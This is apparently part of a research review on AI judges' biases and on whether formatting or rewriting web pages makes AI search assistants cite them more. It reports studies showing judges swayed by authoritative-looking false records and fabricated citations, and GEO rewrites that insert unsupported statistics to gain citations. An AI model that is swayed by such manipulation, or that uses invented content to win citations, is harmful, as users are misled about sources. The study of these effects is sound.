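Style also doesn't explain every error a judge makes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 students' maths answers that a judge had misgraded by two points or more and rewrote them in a standard, polished form with the same reasoning. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by that much. It mostly had difficulty following how students reason.

An AI judge that resists style is only useful if it still detects differences in substance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) set thresholds for seven judges so that they would mostly ignore irrelevant edits. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits, but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%.

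Asking an AI judge for its reasons is unlikely to reveal a bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, but rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations.

### When the answers carry citations

Citations are part of an answer's presentation. They can show that a claim is supported or only make it look supported, and a judge can't tell which without checking the sources.

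*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied how citations relate to which answers people and models prefer. Its main dataset was 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The two answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved papers. The human preferences came from 102 researchers, who could look at the cited papers. Four open models then judged the same pairs without access to those papers.

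The study separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures as

$$D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that point to source i. An answer with four citations to four different papers has a diversity of 2. If three of the four point to the same paper, it drops to 0.81, and if all four do, it is 0.

Hou and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which estimate an overall effect while allowing for differences between groups, such as the assistants that wrote the answers and the subjects of the questions. This matters because a strong assistant might cite widely but win for other reasons. They also accounted for the answers' length and how much content was unique to each answer. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of difference.

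| Who judged | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (unclear) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (unclear) | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (unclear) | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the 95% interval includes zero. The interval for the human effect of diversity, 0.1 to 3.5 points, only just excludes it. All four models preferred diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, but the models couldn't check whether the extra sources supported anything, so they may have been rewarding the appearance of wide reading. These are correlations, so diverse citations may also go with better coverage of the topic in ways that the controls missed.

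If developers use such judges to label preference data, training could push assistants to cite more sources, but that wouldn't by itself favour a bulleted page over a prose one.

### Do people want more citations or fewer?

In an earlier study, *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people prefer answers with more citations. They collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two anonymous assistants, nearly all of which had web search. In a Bradley-Terry model, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that one more normalised unit of citations would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched one from 50% to about 55%.

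They also used a language model to check whether cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users seemed to reward both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to loosely related pages, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source, which a user would miss without reading closely.

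Errors in the automatic labels could also make the two coefficients look more alike. If the checker often confused supporting and irrelevant citations, each group would contain some of the other, and a real difference in users' preferences would look smaller than it is. Checking citations automatically is hard. In a related task, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that an automatic check of whether citations were genuine agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample.

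The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one found a preference for more citations and the other for fewer:

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Members of the public, on their own questions | Researchers |
| Questions | Open-ended requests in about 70 languages, only a fifth of them simple fact lookups | Questions about scientific literature |
| Sources | Each assistant ran its own search | Both answers used the same retrieved papers |
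| Diversity of citations | Not separated from their number | Separated from their number |

The last difference may matter most. An answer with more citations usually cites more sources, so the Search Arena coefficient may partly reflect a preference for variety. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of adding citations while diversity stays the same. That often means citing the same papers again, which researchers could reasonably find tiresome. SciArena's citations also put authors' names and years in the text, so a long string of them makes a sentence harder to read.

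The audience probably also matters. Members of the public may take citations as a sign of care, while researchers know some of the cited papers and can look up the others. Neither study assigned citations at random, so these explanations remain untested.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and more citations lowered it by 6.5, but the intervals were wide and the comparisons covered only one pair of assistants. So the preference for fewer citations isn't unique to SciArena, but in both datasets specialists judged answers to scientific questions.

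### Can a judge tell a good citation from a bad one?

Some ResearchQA answers had citation numbers that didn't match their reference lists. People penalised this by about 10 points per standard deviation, but none of the four models clearly did. A judge can spot this mismatch without access to the sources, so lack of access can't fully explain the difference.

When Hou and colleagues tampered with the references directly, scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years lowered the models' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Random wrong years in the past lowered it more than impossible years in the future, perhaps because they made the sources look outdated. Swapping web addresses between references, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was clear for just two of the models, even though a wrong link may be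 the worst of these faults for a reader who wants to check a claim.

Search access alone doesn't seem to enable models to tell valid references from invalid ones. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with online search on 100 references, half valid and half invalid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing.

Judges can do much better when given the relevant text. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges on answers that cited internet standards that newer documents had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no statement that one replaced the other. Of 24 such errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 and Gemma 4 26B caught 13.

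The researchers then added a line from an incomplete official-looking record saying the old document was still in force. Gemini's catches fell to 1, GPT-5.5's and Claude's to 9 each, and Gemma's to 0. When the same line was called an unverified note, Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most of their lost catches, though false alarms also rose. The judges had the same evidence in both cases but responded to how authoritative the line looked, rather than to its formatting. This is a clear example of presentation outweighing correctness, even in strong models.

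Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding a real or fabricated citation to a claim made seven models hallucinate more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Simple trust in citations can't explain that result, because relying on the citation would have led the model to accept the true claim. The prestige of the cited publication made almost no difference.

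### Which sentences need a citation?

Before an assistant chooses a source, it has to decide whether a sentence needs one. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments on this, using Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged for problems such as vagueness, bias or missing medical sources. In each of 2,596 pairs, one of 402 participants chose the sentence that needed a citation more, and 11 models judged the same pairs.

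People most often wanted citations for medical claims, and the stronger models tended to agree. Elsewhere they differed:

| Kind of sentence | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" by editors | 58.7% | GPT-5 68.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.1%, Llama 70B 74.8% |
| Contains numbers | 61.9% | GPT-5 61.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 61.0%, Mistral Small 48.0% |
| Names a person | 51.7% | GPT-5 48.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 51.2%, Llama 70B 41.3% |

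Ando and Harada think the models learned from Wikipedia which kinds of sentences attract a "citation needed" tag. That's plausible, and it would mean that some citation habits come from pretraining rather than preference training. But this isn't obviously a fault, because experienced editors placed those tags, and the models' choices may match the editors' where the participants' choices didn't.

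Overall, the best model agreed with people on just 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would agree. If two people would also agree on only about 60% of pairs, the models are already doing about as well as they can.

The researchers then used DPO to train five of the models on half of the human choices. Relative to each model's starting level, agreement rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large, but fell slightly for Llama 70B and Mistral Small. Preference training can therefore change an assistant's citation habits when the training data is about citations. But this experiment only tested which sentences get a citation, so it doesn't show whether training changes which pages are cited.

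## Is a page cited more when only its formatting changes?

The most direct test for a formatting bias is to change only the formatting of a page that an assistant has already found, then have the assistant answer again. Two teams came close to this in 2026. Selvam and Ghosh found that a page received more citation markers when its text had headings and lists. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that formatting made little difference to which page a model cited first. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because only Selvam and Ghosh measured how many citation markers a page received.

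### Replaying a search with one page rewritten

Selvam and Ghosh began with the archived GPT-5.4 searches described earlier, which cover ten everyday topics such as travel and personal finance. Before collecting search results, they listed the facts that a good answer to each question should contain. A second model, Grok 4.3, then read each page without its title, address or rank, and had to copy out a passage supporting each fact. A passage counted only if it appeared word for word on the page.

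For each question, they picked two pages from the same batch of results that supported the same fact. Neither the selection software nor the human reviewer could see which pages the assistant had originally cited, so they couldn't favour pairs whose citations looked easy to shift. This produced 113 usable pairs, and a later human check confirmed 103 of them. In the other ten, the two passages were usually on the same topic but didn't make the same claim.

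One page in each pair was the target, chosen by a rule that ignored the results, and the other was its competitor. Grok rewrote the target as a prose version with ordinary paragraphs and a structured version with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table. Both had to contain the same claims, figures and caveats, which a separate Grok pass checked. The versions averaged 583 and 581 words, about half the length of the original pages.

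The researchers put one version into the archived conversation in place of the original text and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. It couldn't run new searches, and software checked that nothing else in the conversation had changed. They also swapped the order of the two pages, which gave four answers per pair. If Y is the number of markers pointing to the target, the effect of structure for one pair is

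$$\Delta = \frac{Y_{\text{structured, higher}} + Y_{\text{structured, lower}}}{2} - \frac{Y_{\text{prose, higher}} + Y_{\text{prose, lower}}}{2}$$

where "higher" and "lower" refer to the target's place relative to its competitor. For incidence, Y is 1 if the answer cites the target at all and 0 if it doesn't. Some questions were about the same underlying fact, so the researchers averaged those pairs, leaving 89 independent results.

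One question asked for a plain-English explanation of the rules on passport validity and blank pages. Both pages in the pair came from the US State Department's travel site, and both said that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip. GPT-5.4 gave the structured version of the target three markers in one order and four in the other, and gave the prose version none, so the average effect was 3.5 markers. The competitor appeared in all four answers.

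Selvam and Ghosh chose this example because it was their clearest contrast. In the Global Entry pair from the first section, using structure instead of prose made no difference.

### More markers, but perhaps no more pages cited

| Outcome | Effect of structured text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Markers pointing to the target | +0.50 | 0.20 to 0.84 |
| Answers that cite the target at all | +4.5 points | −1.4 to 10.4 |
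| Markers pointing to the competitor | −0.02 | −0.28 to 0.24 |
| All markers in the answer | −0.49 | −1.6 to 0.6 |
| Different sources cited | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

The target averaged 2.69 markers as prose and 3.12 as structured text, before weighting each fact equally. The answers didn't contain more citations overall, so the extra markers must have replaced others, though apparently not the competitor's. The other sources in the conversation lost about one marker in total, but the interval for that loss just includes zero.

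Selvam and Ghosh chose incidence as their main outcome before running the replay, and that result is inconclusive. The number of markers was one of 16 secondary tests. With 16 tests, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so they corrected for this, which raised the p-value for the marker count from 0.0022 to 0.033. The result is still significant, but it would be more convincing if the marker count had been the main outcome.

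The changes also varied widely around the average. The target gained markers for 37 of the 89 facts, lost them for 23 and stayed level for 29, so the median change was zero. A publisher who restructured a single page could easily see no benefit or a loss.

The number of separate sentences citing the target also rose by 0.50, so the gain wasn't just extra markers on the same sentence. About half of the gain was on sentences stating a fact that both pages supported, where the assistant could have cited either page and credited the structured one more often. The other half was mostly on sentences with other content from the target. There the assistant may have used more of the page, which is a different effect from preferring one of two equivalent sources.

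Using more of a page could be a bias or an improvement. If headings helped the model find a relevant warning it had missed in the prose, the reader would benefit. Selvam and Ghosh didn't measure whether the answers got better.

### Was it the formatting or the wording?

The prose and structured versions contained the same facts, but only 36% of the structured sentences appeared word for word in the prose. So the experiment measured the combined effect of changing the formatting and the wording.

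In the passport example, the structured and prose versions differ in order and wording as well as formatting. The structured version begins with the heading "Passport Validity for Travel" and then gives the six-month rule. The prose version gives the rule second, after a general sentence about what travellers should understand after receiving a new passport. The structured version says airlines "may refuse boarding", while the prose version says certain airlines "will deny boarding". GPT-5.4's answer used the phrase "may refuse boarding".

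Perhaps the model cited the structured page because its heading matched the question, because the rule came first or because of its phrasing. The first explanation would fit van Dort and Heuss's finding that a name shared by the question and a document mattered a lot for citation. None of these explanations requires bullets themselves to make citation more likely. But a heading that names the topic is part of good formatting, so it would be odd to exclude it completely when measuring the effect of formatting.

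To isolate the effect of formatting, Selvam and Ghosh ran another test in which software put each sentence of the prose version on its own line with a list marker, leaving the words and their order unchanged. Across all 113 pairs, the share of answers citing the list version was 6.7 percentage points higher, with an interval of 1.1 to 12.4 points. Taken alone, this would be decent evidence that list markers make a page more likely to be cited.

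The gain did not appear when the researchers repeated the test on 30 of the 89 facts, chosen without regard to the results. For those 30, the list version was cited less often than the prose in both runs, by 1.7 points in the original and 8.3 points in the repeat. The average of the two runs was −5.0 points, with an interval from −11.7 to 0.8. The overall gain in the original run therefore came entirely from the other 59 facts, and nobody has repeated the test on those.

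The test also used rather bad formatting, with a bullet in front of every sentence on a page. This doesn't group related points or add headings, and few editors would do it. A null result therefore wouldn't show that sensible headings and lists have no effect, but the test does show that adding list markers alone isn't a reliable way to gain citations.

### How much citations vary by chance

GPT-5.4 can write different answers to the same input. Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 of their answers from unchanged inputs. In 15% of cases, the model switched between citing and not citing the target, and in 38% the number of citation markers changed. If a website owner asks an assistant one question before and after editing a page, a new citation is therefore only weak evidence that the edit made a difference.

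This noise also limits the size of effect the experiment could detect. The interval for incidence is 11.8 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 8.5 points. If structured text raises incidence by 4.5 points, this experiment would probably have missed it. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect large enough to matter to publishers.

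More repeats would help only up to a point. The researchers estimate that random variation in the answers accounts for 45% of the variance in their results, and real differences between cases account for the rest. Even with no random variation, the smallest effect they could detect with 89 facts would be about 6.3 points. To detect an effect of 4.5 points with one answer per condition, they would need roughly 320 facts.

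The gain in markers looks more stable. For the 30 facts that the researchers ran twice, it averaged 0.54 the first time and 0.55 the second. But the results for individual facts agreed poorly between runs (correlation 0.26). The average effect seems real for this set of conversations, but the effect on any particular page is close to unpredictable.

These repeats reused the same conversations, so they don't show that the effect would appear with new questions. An earlier set of 100 searches is a partial check, because 49 of the facts appeared in both sets under different questions. If structure helped for a fact in one set, it was, if anything, more likely to hurt for that fact in the other. Only four facts showed an effect on incidence in both sets, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the effect depends on details of the conversation rather than on the fact.

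Selvam and Ghosh also replayed 56 pairs with Grok 4.3 as the answering model. Structured text raised incidence by 5.6 points, but more than half of Grok's first answers broke the required citation format, so the researchers asked it for corrections. Without the corrections, the gain was 0.9 points. So the evidence for a formatting effect comes almost entirely from one model.

### Contests between two nearly identical pages

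Vishwakarma and colleagues gave up realism to get more control. They started with 100 product reviews in 50 categories and had GPT-4o replace the brand, product and publisher names with invented ones, so that a model couldn't favour brands from its training data. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of texts meant to differ in only one factor. For example, a vacuum cleaner "delivers exceptional cleaning" in one text and "might possibly deliver cleaning" in the other, with the same suction figure in both.

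Two of the 18 factors tested were related to formatting. One was whether the text was in organised sections or dense paragraphs. The other was whether related information was kept together or scattered around the page. The second is only partly about formatting, since it changes the order of the information.

For each factor they made 80 pairs. Each pair appeared with three phrasings of the question and in both orders, and the researchers ran each combination five times:

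$$80 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 2{,}400 \text{ trials per factor and model}$$

The test of page order needed only half as many trials, because order was the factor being tested. Across 18 factors and six models, there were 252,000 trials in total. In each trial, the model answered from a made-up search result containing the two texts, and the text it cited first was counted as the winner.

They report the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here the second set is the odds in an even contest, which are 1. A ratio of 3 means that the model cites the first kind of text first three times as often as the second, or 75% of the time, in a typical pair after adjusting for page order. A ratio of 1 means that neither kind has an advantage, and a ratio below 1 means that the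 second kind does.

| Text with the expected advantage | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, not dense | 1.68 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Organised, not scattered | 2.21 | 3.87 | 2.49 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.57 |
| Confident, not hedged | 599 | 754 | 10.6 | 2.67 | 5.44 | 4.75 |
| Claims backed by evidence | 8.00 | >10,000 | 46.3 | 2.73 | 5.91 | 2.09 |
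| Consistent, not self-contradictory | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 2.19 | 4.09 | 1.74 |
| Contains the question's key terms | 9.41 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 5.99 | 14.4 | 40.0 |
| On topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 221 | >10,000 | >10,000 |

The fourth column has two names because the paper lists the model as GPT-5 in its results table but as GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, in its text. The results could be from either one.

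The very large ratios mean that one text won nearly every time, and their exact values have little meaning. The statistical software also gave warnings for several estimates, including Claude's 1.03 for structured text and Gemini's 8.00 for evidence, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures.

For structured text, the ratios ranged from 0.78 (a 44% chance of being cited first) to 1.68 (a 63% chance). Three models leaned towards structure and three towards dense paragraphs, as expected if there were no general effect.

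Organised text did better with all six models, with every ratio above 1, and Claude's ratio corresponds to about an 80% chance. Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that neither formatting factor had an impact, because neither reached statistical significance in enough models. That conclusion is too strong, because a result can miss significance when the test is imprecise. Six results in the same direction are some evidence of an effect, although all six models judged the same texts.

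Missing information mattered much more than formatting. Texts that gave the product's price beat those that omitted it, with odds ratios from 6.26 to more than 10,000. Including technical specifications gave a similar advantage, with odds ratios of 8.63 or more. Texts dated 2026 beat those dated 2019, with odds ratios of at least 14.4. An assistant has good reasons to prefer pages with a price or a recent date, so these preferences aren't biases in themselves.

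The result for hedging is more worrying. In all six models, the estimated penalty for cautious wording was larger than the penalty for self-contradiction. Gemini's ratio was 599 for confident text but only 2.81 for consistent text. A careful reviewer might hedge because the evidence is uncertain, while a page that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. If this held for real pages, confident wording could get worse sources cited, even if headings and bullets couldn't. But the hedged example is absurdly cautious, and a reader might reasonably prefer the confident version too.

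### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two studies' results most likely differ because they measured different outcomes, as described in the first section. Selvam and Ghosh's significant result was an increase in citation markers, which Vishwakarma and colleagues couldn't have seen because they recorded only the first citation.

The results agree much better on similar outcomes. Selvam and Ghosh also recorded which page of the pair the answer cited first. Structure had an effect with a p-value of 0.030, but this rose to 0.332 after the correction for multiple tests, so it counts as inconclusive. For incidence, their answers cited the prose version 53.6% of the time and the structured version 58.0%. As an odds ratio, that is

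$$\frac{0.580 / 0.420}{0.536 / 0.464} \approx 1.2$$

This ratio is within the range of 0.78 to 1.68 that Vishwakarma and colleagues found for structured text, and close to the 1.25 for GPT-5.2, the model in their study most closely related to GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because being cited at all isn't the same as being cited first, and the two ratios come from different statistical models. Still, neither experiment gives good evidence that structure decides which page an assistant cites, but neither rules out a modest effect.

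The number and content of the sources probably matter too. In the two-page contests, the texts were near copies, so once a model had cited one, the other had little to add. In the replayed searches, the target competed with about eleven other documents that covered different parts of the question. Structure could lead the assistant to use more of what only the target contained, which can't happen when both pages have the same content. About half of the extra markers in these searches were on sentences with content other than the shared facts.

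Page order almost completely determined which page was cited first in this experiment, so a weak formatting preference would be hard to see even between near copies. Suppose the page listed first has odds of 1,000 to 1 of being cited first. An odds ratio of 1.68 for structure would raise its chance from 99.90% to 99.94%. Swapping the order of the pages prevents order from biasing the average, but it doesn't make the contests close enough for a weak preference to show.

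The formatting tests are also less precise than the 2,400 trials per model make them look. Each model was run 30 times on each of 80 pairs of texts, and those pairs came from only 20 reviews. More runs reduce random variation in the answers, but they don't show how the result would change with other texts. Vishwakarma and colleagues handled the repeated runs properly in their statistics, but they give no intervals for the odds ratios, so readers can't tell how large an effect the data rule out.

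Selvam and Ghosh suggest that formatting effects depend on realism, the number of competing sources and the outcome. This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in all three, as well as in their models, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Researchers could find out by replaying the same conversations under two instructions, one asking for a citation on every factual sentence and the other for a few key sources, and recording all three outcomes each time. If the gain appeared only under the first instruction, it would mainly be a result of dense citation.

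That would matter in practice because many real answers cite far less than these did. In the replay, GPT-5.4 was instructed to cite every factual sentence, and the median answer in the original searches had 29 markers. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 58,590 answers to questions about US home internet from GPT-5.4 nano with web search, and these cited two different pages on average. When an answer cites only two pages, being cited at all matters far more than getting an extra marker.

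### Other experiments

No one seems to have repeated either experiment independently. The closest result in favour of structure comes from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Feature Engineering for Generative Engine Optimization*. They restructured 200 articles and tested them on six AI search products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The products cited an article for 52.8% of queries, up from 45.0%.

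They also removed one group of edits at a time. The citation rate fell by 3.5 points without the changes to headings, sections and internal links, by 3.1 points without the changes to paragraphs, lists and tables, and by 1.2 points without the bold text and keyword placement. If these figures are right, bold text has much less effect on citations than it does on the reward models discussed earlier.

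This 7.8-point gain falls within Selvam and Ghosh's interval for incidence, but it doesn't strongly confirm their result, because the method also moves keywords, adds links and simplifies sentences. The original and edited articles had an average similarity of 0.843, where 1 means the same meaning. Yu and colleagues take this as proof that the content survived, but their method requires at least 0.95 for a single sentence, so some of the meaning may have changed.

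A more basic problem is that products such as ChatGPT and Perplexity search the live web, and the paper doesn't explain how the edited articles got there or how the products found them. If the researchers pasted the articles into the conversation instead, they tested something other than search. Without that detail, it's hard to know what the 52.8% measures.

5WPR's *Tables vs Bullets in AI Citations* (2026) suggests the opposite. 5WPR is a public relations agency with a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells advice on AI visibility. It took 40 facts from brand websites, such as the number of shades in a make-up range, and wrote each in four ways: in a table row, as a bullet, at the start of a paragraph and in a paragraph's third sentence. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity then answered from sets of documents that each included one of these versions, placed in one of five positions.

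The correct value appeared in 93.5% to 94.6% of the answers for every format. Claude credited the source every time and ChatGPT 99.5% of the time, so formatting could have made almost no difference for either. Perplexity named the publisher in 66% of its answers when the fact was in a table and in 55% when it was in a third sentence. With 200 answers per format, the margin of error on that gap is about 9.5 points, and 5WPR picked out the largest of several differences. When 5WPR also counted numbered citations, Perplexity credited the source at least 91% of the time in every format.

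These results make it less likely that assistants can't find facts in prose. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. They gave four models five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 factual questions and rewrote the pages in 13 ways. One method turned each section into a bulleted list of self-contained facts, and another paraphrased the paragraphs.

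Accuracy depended mostly on whether the rewritten page still contained the answer. When it did, wording, structure and length had little effect. Ross and colleagues didn't measure citations, so a model could have found a fact equally well in both versions but cited one more often. Their questions had short answers, which may be easier to find in prose than a set of conditions or a comparison of prices.

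### Formatting and citations in live search

Studies of live search can't change one page while holding everything else fixed, but they can cover far more pages. Their main difficulty is that well-known websites often have both more formatting and more citations, which can make comparisons between websites misleading. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations when they compared pages across different websites. Among pages on the same website, those with a block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The blocks were more common on websites that the assistants cited often anyway.

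Among pages on the same website, headings, lists and tables also made no clear difference. The estimates were 1% to 3% fewer citations for a typical increase in each. These are averages over 12,038 pages from 1,120 websites, and over answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity models. Each page is counted at most once per answer, so these estimates, like those of Vishwakarma and colleagues, don't capture repeat citations of a page within an answer.

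Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reach a similar conclusion from about two million citations by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Both work for Discovered Labs, a company that tracks AI citations for clients. On third-party websites, pages with a section of frequently asked questions received about 5% more citations, and pages with a summary box received about 4% more. These sections add content as well as formatting, so the effect of formatting alone could be even smaller. In their main analysis, pages that shared more words with the questions had a much larger advantage.

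A small average effect could hide opposite effects in different settings. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) compared pages that GPT-5 cited with pages it visited but didn't cite, using measures such as text length and the number of bulleted lists. In English, the differences mostly matched the usual advice on optimising pages for AI search, but in Japanese they were often reversed. A single learned preference for structured pages doesn't easily explain this, though Japanese websites may also differ in which kinds of page use lists.

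Chen and Koudas also studied how the assistant chooses among the pages it has retrieved, which is the step closest to what the two experiments tested. They sent the questions to GPT-5.4 nano again and recorded the full list of results for each search. Among pages at the same position in the list, those with more headings had 1.28 times the odds of being cited, which would be the difference between a 12% chance and about a 15% chance.

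In the same analysis, "lists" have lower odds of being cited (odds ratio 0.54). The term probably refers to articles such as "the ten best internet providers" rather than pages with bullet points, because the paper groups lists with comparisons and Reddit threads, and later contrasts original sources with roundups and forums. The advantage for headings doesn't prove a formatting effect, since pages with more headings may also be better organised or cover more of the question.

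In these repeated searches, GPT-5.4 nano cited only pages that its own search had returned, so formatting could also affect citations by changing which pages the search finds. Pages whose title or best paragraph closely matched the questions had about 15% more citations than other pages on the same website, and a descriptive heading might help a search engine find such a match. Neither Selvam and Ghosh nor Vishwakarma and colleagues could detect such an effect, because they changed the text only after the search.

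## Does rewriting pages for AI search win citations?

Publishers who want more citations usually rewrite a page instead of only adding headings to it. Editing pages so that AI search systems show or cite them more is usually called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Rewriting can increase the share of an answer that cites a page, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that it makes an assistant cite the page earlier. Because a rewrite changes formatting, wording and content together, even a large gain is weak evidence that formatting helped.

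### Where the 40% figure comes from

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. They took the top five Google results for each question and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, write an answer with citations. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

Their main measure is the share of the answer that cites a page, with more weight on earlier sentences:

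$$V_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_i} |s| \, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

Here S is the set of sentences in the answer, Sᵢ is the set of those that cite page i, |s| is the number of words in a sentence and pos(s) is its place in the answer. In a ten-sentence answer, a word in the last sentence counts about 40% as much as one in the first. Sentences that cite several pages split their words equally between them. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 100%, so an even split between five pages would give each 20%. The measure is closer to citation count than to incidence.

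Unedited pages averaged a 19.3% share. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41% but a gain of only 7.9 percentage points. On Perplexity, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. *GEO* reports gains of "up to 40%", but people often repeat the figure without the "up to". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one set-up.

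None of the nine methods was designed to add headings, lists or bold. The closest ones changed the wording. Making the text more fluent raised the share to 24.7%, and simplifying it raised the share to 22.0%. The two strongest methods added content, either quotations or statistics. In one example, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots and jobs, with no source for the number.

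That may be typical of the statistics method. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to descriptions of 80 fictional products. The method's prompt permits hypothetical data, and an automatic check flagged all 80 rewrites for numbers that the product specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". An assistant that cites such a page more often is failing its users because of the invented content, not the formatting.

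### Most of the methods failed a broader test

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) retested most of these methods in *C-SEO Bench* and found that they rarely work. The benchmark has more than 1,900 questions in six domains. Three involve recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and three involve answering questions (from the web, about news and about debates). The researchers added two methods of their own. "Content improvement" combines the other edits in one rewrite, and "LLM guidance" puts a Markdown summary at the top of the page.

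The paper measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite, so a page that moved from third to first gained two places. It counts nine methods, which makes 54 combinations of method and domain, although its results table lists ten methods. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no combination had a statistically significant gain. With GPT-4o mini, only three did: LLM guidance for retail goods (0.36 places) and video games (0.24), and content improvement for retail goods (0.18).

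For web questions, this is good evidence that the effect is close to zero. Quotations, the best method in *GEO*, moved the page by 0.00 places, and the paper's standard deviation implies a margin of error of only about 0.11 places. The debate results are less precise. Fluency moved the page up 0.32 places, with a margin of about 0.27, so the effect may be real even though it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

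The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku were worse than "no significant gain" suggests. In retail, every method made the model cite the product later, by 0.29 to 0.82 places on average. With 500 questions, losses that large are probably not due to chance. Puerto and colleagues tested only for improvements, so their significance tests couldn't detect these losses.

Both methods behind the three successes add formatting, but they also change the text, so the successes can't be credited to formatting alone. In the paper's example of content improvement, a plain description of a gaming keyboard gains bold headings such as "Unmatched Performance and Durability", which is also a sales claim. The Markdown summary repeats a page's main points at the top. Neither method produced a significant gain in question answering, the task closest to citing a source for a fact.

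### What happens when everyone rewrites

Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the competing pages used the same method, from one in ten to all of them. The average gain per page fell steadily as more pages adopted it, partly because one page can move up only if another moves down. The average gain therefore has to approach zero when every page uses the method, however well it works. A publisher that follows the same advice as its competitors shouldn't expect the gains that early adopters got.

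Aggarwal and colleagues had seen something similar when they rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. They present this as good news for small websites. When they made every page more fluent, the changes ranged from −4.4% to 5.2%, although the same method had raised a page's share by 28% when they applied it to one page.

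### Words or order?

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with *GEO* to the papers' different measures. *GEO* counts how many words of the answer cite a page, while *C-SEO Bench* measures citation order. A model can cite a page in more sentences without citing it earlier. I think this is probably the main reason.

They also argue that the position-adjusted scores in *GEO* support them, because these are lower than the plain word counts. This argument fails because the adjustment lowers the score for unedited pages too. The score falls from 27.8% to 27.2% for pages with added quotations and from 19.5% to 19.3% for unedited pages, so the gain from adding quotations shrinks only from 8.3 points to 7.9. The remaining gain doesn't show that the model cited the page earlier either, because the adjusted score also rises when a page gets more sentences in the same part of the answer.

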